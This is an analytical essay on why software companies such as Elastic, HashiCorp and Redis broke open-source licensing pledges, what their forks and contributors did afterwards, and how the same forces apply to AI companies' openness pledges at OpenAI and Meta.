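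On 16 October 2018, MongoDB replaced the AGPL with its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). A company may still sell an SSPL program as a service, but it must then publish all the software it uses to provide that service, even if it has not modified the program. MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* lists management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software, among others. The published code must be enough for someone else to run the same service.

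To comply with the SSPL, a large cloud provider would have to give away much of the software behind its business. That is nearly impossible, according to *OSS*, a 2025 commentary by the software analyst firm RedMonk, so the license works much like a ban on competing services.

MongoDB submitted the SSPL to the Open Source Initiative for approval and eventually gave up. The main obstacle was a rule that an open-source licence must not restrict other software distributed with the program. MongoDB had expected this objection and discussed the rule in its submission, a copy of which is on a Debian (2018) mailing list. The company had already applied the licence to its code before submitting it. Its co-founder Eliot Horowitz told reviewers on the Open Source Initiative's *Approval* thread that he understood their concern about the timing, but that it had been "necessary for us as a public company".

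MongoDB said it had spent about $300 million on research and development over a decade, while cloud vendors captured the value of successful open projects and gave little back. It also said that some organisations, especially "international cloud vendors", had begun to test the limits of the AGPL, and that it would rather write a clearer licence than go to court.

Kühn (2018), who created the AGPL's network clause, suggests a commercial motive for MongoDB's change in *Toward Community-Oriented, Public & Transparent Copyleft Policy Planning*. MongoDB also sold private licences to customers who could not accept the public one, and a stricter public licence gives more customers a reason to buy one. He knew of no AGPL project run by a charity or owned by many contributors that had complained of the problem MongoDB described.

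Zaitsev (2018), a critic in the same market, accepted in *Percona Statement on MongoDB Community Server License Change* that MongoDB was "fully within its rights" to change the licence, but wrote that doing so with immediate effect was disrespectful to users. MongoDB had made no promise to keep the AGPL, so this case shows how relicensing works rather than how a pledge fails.

### Elastic, January 2021

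In April 2018, in a sentence AWS quotes, Elastic said it had not changed the licence of "any of the Apache 2.0 code" of Elasticsearch, Kibana and two other programs, "and we never will". A defender could argue that Elastic meant only the code that existed then, which anyone can still use under the Apache licence. An earlier Elastic post from the same year does make that narrower promise, since it refers to "existing" code.

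Elastic's own words in 2021 make this defence hard to accept. In *Doubling down on open, Part II*, Elastic announced that it was "moving our Apache 2.0-licensed source code in Elasticsearch and Kibana" to new licences, which is almost exactly what it had said it would never do. If the promise had covered only old code, Elastic would have had no reason to add a footnote about changed circumstances.

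Users of the new versions could choose between the SSPL and the Elastic License, which Elastic wrote itself and soon simplified. Under the second version of the Elastic License, people may use, change and pass on the software, but they may not offer it to others as a managed service, bypass the licence keys that protect paid features, or remove legal notices. A cloud provider that wanted to sell the new Elasticsearch as a service therefore had to publish its own systems under the SSPL or make a deal with Elastic.

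Elastic blamed cloud companies, particularly Amazon, for selling its software without contributing. It also complained of trademark misuse and of rivals taking "inspiration" from its proprietary code. It said most users would notice no difference, because over 90 percent of new downloads were already under the Elastic License. But the version under that license was the default download, so the figure does not show that users preferred those terms.

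### HashiCorp, August 2023

HashiCorp made its licensing promise in the same post that asked outside contributors to sign away control. In *Introducing a CLA to Open Source Contributions*, a co-founder wrote that the company was "not interested in exotic licensing schemes" and was "committed to keeping" its open-source software under the same licence, which for most projects was the Mozilla Public License, a mild form of copyleft. The post presented the contributor agreement as a way to remove legal doubt.

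On 10 August 2023, HashiCorp announced that all future releases of its products would use the Business Source License. The database company MariaDB created this licence as a template. *HashiCorp's New Licensing* (Mitchell, 2023) explains that a company using it specifies which uses are free, how long the restrictions last, and which open licence applies afterwards.

HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) allows business use except in paid products that compete with HashiCorp's own. Each version automatically moves to the open-source Mozilla licence four years after publication, so the open version stays four years behind. A version from September 2023 becomes open source in September 2027, and as of December 2026 no HashiCorp release under this licence had reached its date.

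Four-year-old software is a poor substitute for the current version, particularly for tools that have to work with changing cloud services. But the conversion is a firmer promise than anything in HashiCorp's earlier post, because it is part of the licence and HashiCorp cannot cancel it for a version it has already released. The company could still choose a more restrictive licence for the next version.

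More than a hundred businesses and projects signed a manifesto objecting that nobody could be sure what counted as competing, or whether HashiCorp would change its mind. The licence text, as updated in October 2023, settles one of these worries, since a product that does not compete when first sold does not become a competitor later just because HashiCorp adds new features.

HashiCorp said that other vendors were profiting from its work "without providing material contributions back". HashiCorp co-founder Armon Dadgar told Runtime, in *As HashiCorp adopts the BSL*, that the change was aimed at independent software firms reselling its programs, not the big cloud providers. He estimated that HashiCorp employees wrote more than 95 percent of the code in a new release.

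The company also changed how it described its promises. According to Edge, the introduction to its contributor agreement used to say the purpose was to ensure that projects "remain licensed under Free and Open Source licenses". HashiCorp changed "Free and Open Source licenses" to "source code-available licenses" but kept the legal terms, which had always allowed a change of licence. Runtime reports that after it embedded a video of the founders discussing their commitment to open source, somebody at HashiCorp made the video private.

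HashiCorp's commitment had no end date and left no room for revision, so it counts as broken. It did not include the word "never", however, and the breach is less blatant than Elastic's.

### Redis, March 2024

On 22 August 2018, Redis, then called Redis Labs, wrote that its core program "is BSD and will always remain BSD" (Redis, 2018). The company had just restricted some add-on modules and wanted to reassure users about the core. The program's creator, writing as antirez, used almost the same words. *Redis modules and the Commons Clause* (Edge, 2018) quotes another company page promising that the core "always will remain" under the BSD licence.

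Edge doubted the assurance at the time, noting that at least some contributors had signed an agreement that might allow Redis Labs, or a future buyer, to relicense the project. The company had also complained that the BSD licence let cloud providers profit from Redis, and said "this must be changed".

Redis dropped the BSD licence for new versions on 20 March 2024. From version 7.4 on, users had to choose between the SSPL and the Redis Source Available License, which mainly restricts selling the software or offering it to others as a managed service. Cloud providers could host the new versions only after agreeing terms with Redis. The announcement quoted a Microsoft executive in support. Redis also began requiring every new contributor to sign an agreement. It had not needed one for earlier outside code, because the BSD licence already allowed the company to reuse that code under stricter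 terms.

Redis said it had sponsored most of the development while most commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers. ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete"* reports that the company saw no other way to compete with Amazon and Google. Redis also said that separate licences for the core and the modules had made the product awkward to package. It acknowledged that Redis was no longer open source. The 2018 promise had said "always", so the change broke it.

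| | MongoDB, 2018 | Elastic, 2021 | HashiCorp, 2023 | Redis, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier promise | None about future licences | "we never will" | "committed to keeping" the same licence | "will always remain BSD" |
| Old licence | AGPL (copyleft) | Apache (permissive) | Mozilla (mild copyleft) | BSD (permissive) |
| New licence | SSPL | SSPL or Elastic License | Business Source License | SSPL or Redis Source Available License |
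| Main target | Cloud providers | Cloud providers, above all Amazon | Firms reselling its tools | Cloud providers |
| Outcome | No pledge to break | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The licence changes by Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis led to forks, which are independent projects that continue from the last open version. These forks are called OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey. Elastic and Redis later added an open licence again.

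### Did rivals take without giving?

The companies have a good argument. Developing a database is expensive, and a cloud provider can sell access to it without paying for that work. If customers prefer to buy from the provider they already use, the company that developed the database may struggle to fund the next version. Redis argued in 2018 that this practice discourages investment in open source generally.

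How much the rivals gave back varied by project. CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities, examined who wrote the code in *What Happens to Relicensed Open Source Projects and Their Forks?* (2025). Elastic employees consistently accounted for over 95 percent of the lines added to and deleted from Elasticsearch. Only two outsiders contributed to Terraform in the year before its licence changed, and neither contributed much. These findings support Elastic's and HashiCorp's complaints.

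AWS disputed Elastic's version. It listed nine changes it had submitted to Elasticsearch and more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the open search library on which Elasticsearch depends. Most of this work went to Lucene, which Elastic did not own, and nine changes to Elasticsearch is few for a company running a large business on it.

The complaint fits Redis poorly. In the year before the license change, about a dozen employees of other companies together made almost twice as many commits, or recorded changes, as Redis's own staff, according to CHAOSS. They worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, including some of the cloud businesses that Redis accused of exploiting its investment. Counting commits doesn't measure the size of each change, and this count excludes the modules that Redis developed separately. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Redis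 was doing most of the work on the core.

Critics reply that the companies had gained a great deal from being open. Developers could try the software without asking for a budget, build their systems around it, and then persuade their employers to buy support or extra features. According to Runtime, releasing a program under a permissive licence was almost standard for such start-ups. RedMonk describes company after company using permissive licences to gain users quickly, then tightening the terms when it came time to make money. Edge compares this to a bait-and-switch, though he says the strict definition does not really fit.

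Both arguments can be right, because a company may bear most of the costs and still owe much of its success to users who relied on its promise. But the free-riding argument cannot explain why Elastic and Redis said "never" and "always" in their promises. Any open-source licence lets competitors sell the software, so a company that could not accept this could have used a stricter licence from the start or promised less.

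### Was the shock real?

Amazon launched its Elasticsearch service in 2015, three years before Elastic's promise. In the same 2018 post that promised to keep the BSD licence, Redis complained that cloud providers were earning hundreds of millions of dollars. The pressure may have grown later, and Amazon released its own Elasticsearch distribution in 2019, but both companies already knew about the threat when they made their pledges.

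MongoDB's claim is harder to judge. In January 2019 Amazon released DocumentDB, a service that imitates MongoDB, and some people cited it as proof that the SSPL was necessary. RedMonk replies that even Amazon could not have built and tested a database in the short time since MongoDB announced the licence change. Work on DocumentDB must have begun while MongoDB was still under the AGPL, and it did not use MongoDB's code. RedMonk concludes that the AGPL had been enough to keep Amazon, though perhaps not Chinese providers, away from the code. The SSPL could not stop DocumentDB, because a licence covers only those who use the code.

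HashiCorp's trouble was more visible in its share price, which had fallen 67 percent since the company went public in December 2021. Revenue growth had also been slowing across business software. These declines make the financial strain credible, but they do not show that resellers caused it.

RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) compared the revenue of MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp before and after they relicensed. Revenue kept rising at all three, at a rate not materially different from before. After relicensing, MongoDB's market value rose sharply, Elastic's grew moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the three was profitable yet. DeVault (2021), a critic of Elastic, argued in *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic* that Amazon was not taking Elastic's business, because Elastic had "cleared half a billion dollars" the previous year.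 If RedMonk is right that Elastic was not yet profitable, that figure can only have been revenue, and a company with that much revenue can still be short of money.

RedMonk compared only three companies, all of them its clients, and their results depend on much besides a licence. Redis was privately owned, so it published no comparable accounts. Nobody knows what the companies' revenue would have been without the licence changes. If cloud competition was about to slow growth, steady growth could mean that relicensing worked. The figures are still awkward for the companies, because they show neither a collapse before relicensing nor a clear gain after it.

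Investors may have mattered as much as rivals. RedMonk attributes the trend largely to investor pressure, and the timing fits. MongoDB changed its licence a year after going public, HashiCorp after 20 months and Elastic after a little over two years. But Confluent, another software company, restricted parts of its platform two and a half years before it went public. Under the earlier test, the gain from breaking a pledge can rise because shareholders want faster growth, even if no new competitor has appeared.

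### When a foundation owns the project

A company can give up some control over a program by donating it to a neutral foundation. Synadia, for example, donated NATS, which lets parts of a large computer system exchange messages, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. On 24 April 2025, however, CNCF disclosed in *Protecting NATS and the Integrity of Open Source* that Synadia had given notice that it intended to "withdraw" the project and put it under the Business Source License.

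Synadia made the same argument as HashiCorp. According to The Stack's *We want it back*, it said that it did 97 percent of the work and that the project had failed to thrive under CNCF. CNCF replied that over 700 other organisations had contributed and that it had spent more than $90,000 on security audits. Runtime's *How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF* reports that CNCF's charter did not allow such a licence. None of CNCF's more than 200 projects had tried to leave in this way before.

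A week later, CNCF (2025) announced a settlement. NATS stayed under the Apache licence, the foundation kept the website address and code repositories, and Synadia agreed to hand over its two trademark registrations. Collison (2025), who created NATS and runs Synadia, later gave a milder account in *Synadia and the NATS project*, writing that the company had been considering a separate business version under the restrictive licence. Whichever account is right, the donated project stayed open when its main developer wanted to restrict a version of it, so this pledge counts as kept under strain.

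CNCF could not have stopped Synadia from building a restricted version of NATS under another name, because NATS has a permissive licence. CNCF itself says there are proper ways to do this. Synadia could not take the project's public identity, but even this protection was uncertain while Synadia still held the trademark registrations. Anyone checking a donated project should therefore find out whether the donor has transferred the trademarks as well as the code.

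The type of foundation also affects how easily a project's licence can change. Edge points out that the Linux Foundation is a trade association whose members are often competitors. Kubernetes, a widely used CNCF program for managing cloud software, requires contributor agreements, so he can just about imagine its members agreeing on a different licence. He thinks a charity such as the Python Software Foundation would find it much harder to change a licence, because its charter requires it to serve the public.

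A company can also restrict access without changing the licence. Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, gives the example of Linkerd, another CNCF project. Its sponsor, Buoyant, put the ready-to-use stable releases behind a paywall and left the rest of the project open.

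## Who can leave, and what their leaving costs the company

*Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) reports that in October 2024, eight months after putting Linkerd's stable releases behind a paywall, Buoyant announced that it had doubled its recurring revenue and become profitable. Perforce, which owns Puppet, a program for managing large numbers of computers, met more resistance. It kept Puppet's code open but let the public version fall several releases behind the one it sells, and in January 2025 a fork called OpenVox appeared. Buoyant employed all of Linkerd's maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, whereas Puppet had many independent consultants who knew the program and made their living from it.

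Leaving penalizes a company only if the people who object have somewhere to go and the means to move, and if the company loses something it wants to keep. If any of these conditions is missing, the company can expect to lose few users or staff it values by breaking its pledge. A company that relicenses to get rid of a rival may even welcome that rival's departure.

### Which contributors left

*The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024), the CHAOSS study of relicensed programs, has the most detailed figures on contributors. Foster collected the commits to the main code repositories of Elasticsearch, Terraform, Redis and their forks. To find out who employed each programmer, she used the company named in their profile on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, or a company email address on any of their commits. Where neither helped, she searched LinkedIn and other sites or asked people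 in the project. She did this only for frequent contributors, those with at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, or five for the smaller projects.

The table compares the year before each licence change with the year after or, for Redis, the six months after. The last column uses Foster's counts to estimate roughly how many programmers the company would need to replace the outside contributors. It divides the outsiders' commits before the change by the average for a frequent contributor on the company's staff.

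| Program | Frequent contributors on staff, before and after | Frequent outside contributors, before and after | Outsiders' share of commits, before and after | Programmers needed to replace the outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 67, then 65 | 3, then 2 | 1%, then 1% | 1 |
| Terraform | 21, then 24 | 2, then 2 | 1%, then 1% | 0.3 |
| Redis | 6, then 7 | 12, then 0 | 54%, then 0% | 12 |

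Redis had depended on outside contributors, while Elastic and HashiCorp had almost none to lose. Techzine's *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance* reports that one of Redis's five maintainers worked at Amazon and another at Alibaba. Several of the outside contributors' employers sold Redis as a cloud service. The new licence threatened that business, so they had good reason to pay the same people to do the same work on a fork. The fork, Valkey, started eight days after the licence change, under the old BSD licence and hosted by the Linux Foundation. Of its 29 frequent contributors in the first six months, 18 had previously worked on Redis.

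Foster's method could exaggerate the loss, because six months is a short time to make five commits. But the 12 outsiders had averaged 27 commits each in the previous year. Some of them made one to three commits after the change, which Foster thinks were probably work already in progress.

*Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025) reports a smaller loss. Of the 24 people who had contributed to Redis in the four months before the fork, 9 contributed nothing in the following year, while 13 worked faster than before. This is compatible with the larger count because Visser's 24 include Redis employees, who were the ones who sped up. Visser published the analysis at Percona, which sells support for Valkey.

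Redis's staff made 154 commits in the six months after the change, nearly as many as the 164 they had made in the whole year before. Judging by Foster's percentages, the total pace of commits still fell by about 30 percent. Replacing a dozen programmers is expensive, but a company that hoped to win back even a small part of the cloud providers' revenue could accept the loss. The estimate of 12 programmers may also be too high, because outsiders added only 12 percent of the new lines of code, although a few very large changes inflated the staff's share.

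*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Afzali and Link, 2026), a Creighton University study, examined four programs in the year before and the year after relicensing: MongoDB, Terraform, Elastic's Kibana and Confluent's Schema Registry, which keeps data formats consistent between systems. The study sorted contributors into core, regular and occasional, and separated company staff from outsiders. It found no mass exodus of outside core contributors. Some core contributors did less, while some inactive people became active. Overall activity was mostly stable or declined modestly, and company staff made most of the commits both before and after.

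All four resembled Elasticsearch more than Redis. The results for Terraform, the only program in both studies, were similar in each. Lumbard and colleagues suggest that relicensing may stall a community's growth. This effect would be easy to miss because a count of people who left a project doesn't include those who never joined.

### Did customers leave?

In RedMonk's 2024 comparison, revenue growth at MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp barely changed after relicensing. This is indirect evidence that paying customers did not leave in large numbers, since their leaving should have slowed growth.

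But revenue figures cannot show who left. A company may lose some customers and earn more from the rest, or lose free users who would have become customers years later. HashiCorp had relicensed only a year before RedMonk published the comparison, so customers with long contracts may not yet have had a chance to leave. The decline in HashiCorp's market value, which might look like a penalty, did not stop IBM from buying the company for $6.4 billion, the price given in *OpenTofu vs. Terraform* (Massow, 2026).

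Free users seem to have moved more than paying customers did. In a March 2026 talk, Foster roughly estimated usage from the number of people who had bookmarked or copied each project on GitHub. By that measure, the relicensed programs lost some users to the forks, especially to OpenTofu and Valkey, which had foundation backing from the start. However, bookmarks are weak evidence of use, and free users can leave without immediately affecting revenue.

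### Why Elastic and Redis went back

Elastic announced on 29 August 2024 that it would also let users choose the AGPL, the copyleft licence MongoDB had abandoned in 2018. Redis did the same on 1 May 2025, starting with version 8. Both kept their restrictive licences as alternatives.

Elastic's founder denied that the 2021 change had been a mistake. He wrote that the company had known it would cause a fork, and that "while it was painful, it worked". By his account, Amazon was now fully invested in OpenSearch, customers were less likely to confuse the two products, and AWS had named Elastic partner of the year. He said he had always hoped that Elastic would eventually feel safe being open source again.

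Redis's chief executive gave a similar account but admitted more damage. Trollope (2025), in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, wrote that the earlier move to the SSPL "achieved our goal", because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but that it had hurt relations with the Redis community. The program's creator, antirez, had rejoined the company five months before the AGPL announcement and pressed for that licence. He found that colleagues had been debating the idea since before the company adopted the SSPL. He thought the SSPL had failed because the community never accepted it as an open licence. He also wanted his own new code to be open source, and hoped he had "contributed a little bit" to the decision.

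Redis and Elastic both counted the departure of their biggest cloud competitors as a success. Losing other people may still have mattered to Redis, which lost its outside contributors, acknowledged the harm and returned to an open licence after 13 months. Elastic lost hardly any contributors and took three and a half years to do the same. By then an open licence had also become less risky for both companies, because the largest cloud providers had invested in forks and had less reason to come back. The companies' statements don't show how much this mattered compared with pressure from users, and both had an interest in presenting the change as part of a plan.

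The return was also incomplete. The AGPL is stricter than the BSD licence that Redis had promised to keep, so the promise remains broken. Techzine reports that Redis still requires a contributor agreement that would let the company change the licence again.

### The forks in 2026

The forks stayed active after the original programs reopened. Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation 18 days after Elastic's announcement. Outsiders had already been doing more of the work. Amazon's frequent contributors wrote 80 percent of new lines in the first year, but 63 percent in the last year before the transfer. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSearch Software Foundation Marks 1-Year Anniversary* reports that downloads then rose by 78 percent in a year, to more than 1 billion in total. The OpenSearch Software Foundation has since put the total above 2 billion. These totals are a poor measure of the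 number of users because automated systems can download the same program many times.

RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) compared the development of Redis and its fork Valkey. Forks typically decline soon after they start, but Valkey had slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of 2025. It also drew code from more organisations, though Amazon supplied by far the most contributors, with 30.

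| Fork | Frequent contributors in the first year | Position by 2026 | Licence of the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch (2021) | 9 people, 7 of them at Amazon | Linux Foundation project since September 2024 | AGPL available since 2024 |
| OpenTofu (2023) | 31 people at 11 organisations | CNCF project since April 2025; 9.8 million downloads | Still the Business Source License |
| Valkey (2024) | 52 people at 13 companies | More than ten cloud services offer it | AGPL available since 2025 |

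The reported size of these communities depends heavily on who counts as a contributor. Foster's 52 Valkey contributors each made at least five commits in the first year. AWS's *Valkey turns two* counts more than 225 contributors over two years. Valkey reports 346 for 2025 alone, but that includes anyone who reported a problem or proposed a change.

Many users never left the original programs. Surveys and download counts do not track individual users, so they cannot show how many of those who left came back. In a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, 53 percent of developers using the web framework Django stored temporary data in Redis and 7 percent in Valkey. Redgate (2026) lists Redis among the databases that gained popularity in the first half of the year. Elasticsearch also kept most of its users while it was closed. OpenLogic's *The Top Open Source Databases and Big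 Data Technologies of 2025* (2025) puts OpenSearch's usage in 2024 at roughly half of Elastic's.

Customers of the cloud providers moved in larger numbers. AWS says that tens of thousands of its customers have moved hundreds of thousands of database clusters to Valkey. AWS sells that service and benefits from advertising the figure, but it shows that leaving is much easier when a supplier offers a ready replacement. The outside contributors had not returned to Redis by late 2025 either. Visser found that Redis employees were still doing most of the work six months after the AGPL became available.

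A successful fork does not force a company to reopen its code. Terraform and MongoDB were both still source-available in March 2026, according to RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026). MongoDB never faced a fork, but HashiCorp's Terraform did, and that fork, OpenTofu, is growing quickly. HashiCorp may have kept its license because it had few outside contributors to win back, but Elastic also had few and still reopened its code. No single explanation fits all four companies.

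### What carries over to AI

If a company releases an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, people who download them can keep using them after the company changes its policy, just as they can keep using the last open version of a database. Continuing the work is much harder with a model. In OpenTofu's first year, 19 people at three companies wrote about 80 percent of the new code. A small team can also adapt an existing AI model, but building its successor would require a new training run, and few organisations can pay for one at the leading edge. A company that releases weights therefore has less reason to fear a fork than a software company does.

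Large customers can do a company more damage by leaving, but they do not always want a safety pledge kept, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department showed. A customer that mainly wants a capable model has little reason to leave when the company weakens a safety pledge, since most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on other people.

Staff are better placed to punish a breach. Experienced AI researchers are hard to replace, and they may hear of a planned change before the public does. Employees can be very powerful when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped bring back its dismissed chief executive by threatening to leave, though they were defending a leader rather than a safety pledge.

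The resignations of February 2026 were a weaker kind of pressure. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 16 February that some of the researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit in the past week, warning of risks. Eight days later, Anthropic's version 3.0 took effect and ended the company's general commitment to pause. Any pressure the departures put on Anthropic to keep that commitment was not enough.

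This is an imperfect test because Anthropic had probably done most of the drafting before the researchers left, and they may have been objecting to something else. The following months are more informative. By July Anthropic had strengthened the rules on outside review but had not restored the general duty to pause. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, but its upcoming Astra model is a more likely cause than resignations six months earlier.

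The contrast with Redis helps explain why the departures had so little visible effect. The Redis contributors left as a group, took a working copy of the program and had employers willing to pay for its development. A researcher who resigns from an AI company leaves the model and the computers behind. She may not find a firmer pledge elsewhere, because the other leading developers' frameworks also let them consider rivals' behaviour. Her departure also removes someone who might have argued inside the company against the next change.

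Resignations can hurt a company if they deter recruits. But that harm builds slowly, while a new version of Anthropic's policy can take effect the day it is published. Employees who want to stop a change would have to learn of it while it is still a draft and threaten to resign as a group.

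## Whether the promise still pays: openness pledges by AI companies

Since AI companies have little reason to fear a fork, whether they stay open depends more on their own interest. Giving a model away can win users, attract researchers who want their work seen, and push down the prices rivals charge. It can also help sell a complement, a product people use along with the model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia, which sells AI chips, gains from every new model that creates demand for them.

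A company has less reason to give away its best model once it starts selling access to it. In an invented example, a company that earns its money from advertising gains $300 million a year in goodwill, recruits and outside improvements by giving away its best model. It loses no sales because it doesn't sell access to the model. Two years later it sells access for $1 billion a year, and free copies would take 40 percent of those sales. Giving the model away would now cost $400 million a year, more than it brings in. If the company gave away last year's model instead, the benefit might fall to $200 million, but only 10 percent of paying customers would settle for the older model, at a cost of $100 million. The company does best by selling its newest model and giving away an old one.

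### What a company can open

An AI company can publish research describing how it built a model, and the code for training or running it. It can publish the weights, which let anyone with enough computing power run and adapt the model. It can also publish the training data, which outsiders need to check what the model learned from or to rebuild it from scratch.

Companies often call a model open when they have published only the weights. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires code and detailed information about the data, all on terms that let anyone use the system for any purpose. Anyone relying on an openness pledge therefore needs to know which of these the company promised, because a company can stop publishing one while continuing to publish another.

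### OpenAI: from publishing to selling access

OpenAI said in its founding announcement, in December 2015, that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. In its certificate of incorporation, it added that it would seek to open source its technology "when applicable". Neither phrase committed OpenAI to publishing every model.

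In January 2016, within a month of the pledge, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, wrote to his fellow founders that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Elon Musk agreed at the time, and OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with him. The first clear public notice came in April 2018, when OpenAI's charter said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing.

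OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger.

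OpenAI never released the weights of the next model, GPT-3. It sold access instead, and gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could run so large a model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. By March 2023, it was also withholding research details. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

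| OpenAI release | Research | Code for running it | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Detailed paper | Yes | Yes, in stages | No |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Detailed paper | No | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Results, but not size or method | No | No | No |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Design, but little on the data | Yes | Yes | No |

What a company withholds, and when it changes course, suggests whether its real reason is safety or competition. A company worried mainly about misuse should withhold whatever would help an attacker, and release a model once it has become harmless. If its main worry is rivals, it should withhold whatever would help them catch up, whether or not it is dangerous, and reconsider when the market changes.

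Safety explains the decision to withhold GPT-2 well. OpenAI had no product to protect in early 2019, and it released the full model once its fears had eased. The explanation fits GPT-4 less well. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety at that point, though safety would likely matter more later. Knowing what hardware OpenAI used would help a rival plan its own training but would hardly help a criminal, although OpenAI could answer that helping more developers build powerful models is itself dangerous.

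OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 closed is also hard to explain by safety. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, which it described as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, so GPT-3 had stayed closed for five years. By then other developers were giving away much stronger models. Danger cannot still have been the reason, though OpenAI may have seen no demand for an outdated model.

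OpenAI returned to open weights after a market shock. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave away R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning models, and within two weeks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Safety still affected the release, which OpenAI delayed for more tests. It also trained a version of the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and that version did not reach the High level in its Preparedness Framework. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing its weights.

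Competition is a better explanation than safety for what OpenAI withheld and when it changed course, although safety clearly influenced some releases. OpenAI's openness pledge counts as amended with notice, because the company had never promised to publish everything and announced in 2018 that it would publish less.

### Meta: when the business model changed

Meta gave the clearest account of how openness served its business. In July 2024 it released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg (2024) called it the first open-source model at the frontier, wrote that Meta was committed to open source AI, and gave three business reasons. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones. Outsiders would improve the model and the tools around it. And Meta, unlike its closed rivals, did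 not make its money by selling access to models, so giving one away would not undercut its revenue.

That last reason amounted to an unwritten condition on the pledge. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta made.

Zuckerberg added further caveats in July 2025, in a letter on what he called personal superintelligence. According to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*, he wrote that AI safety would be critical and that Meta would think carefully about what to open source. On an earnings call the same day, he also gave investors a commercial reason for caution. He said that some models had become too big for most people to run, and that Meta was considering whether sharing them mainly helped competitors.

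Meta stopped releasing its best model openly in April 2026. It released Muse Spark without weights, a paper on its design or a public account of the method, according to *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would include new open source models. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* quotes a similar promise to "resume releasing some open source models soon", though releasing one small model would have satisfied either promise.

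In August, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, Zuckerberg promised that the company would also open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Outsiders could check whether Meta kept this promise. In September Meta released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it launched the still stronger Muse Wonder as a closed model. Three days later it published the weights of version 1.2, with extra safety training, as Muse Spark Open.

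| Meta model | Released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Weights under Meta's own licence; companies with over 700 million monthly users needed permission |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Weights under the Apache licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Closed at release; Meta would not say whether it would open it |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed |
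| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Weights under the Muse Model License |

Only Glimmer, the smallest of the Muse models, has a standard open-source licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes Muse Spark Open's new licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and that the licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

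Large companies that sell the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement with Meta. Riley puts the threshold at $20 million of revenue over twelve months, while Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, puts it at $20 million a month. Lambert adds that the terms also cover the model's output, so it is legally unclear whether developers can use that output to train other models. These restrictions make the model the AI equivalent of source-available software. The rule for hosts addresses the same complaint database companies made about cloud providers, but Meta wrote it into the licence before anyone had built a business on the model.

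The business explanation fits Meta closely. In 2024 Meta said it could afford openness because it did not sell access to its models. By October 2026 it was offering Muse Wonder to developers through an API and reserving the fullest version for subscribers to its coding tool (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). It gave away an older model and sold the newest, as the hypothetical company above would.

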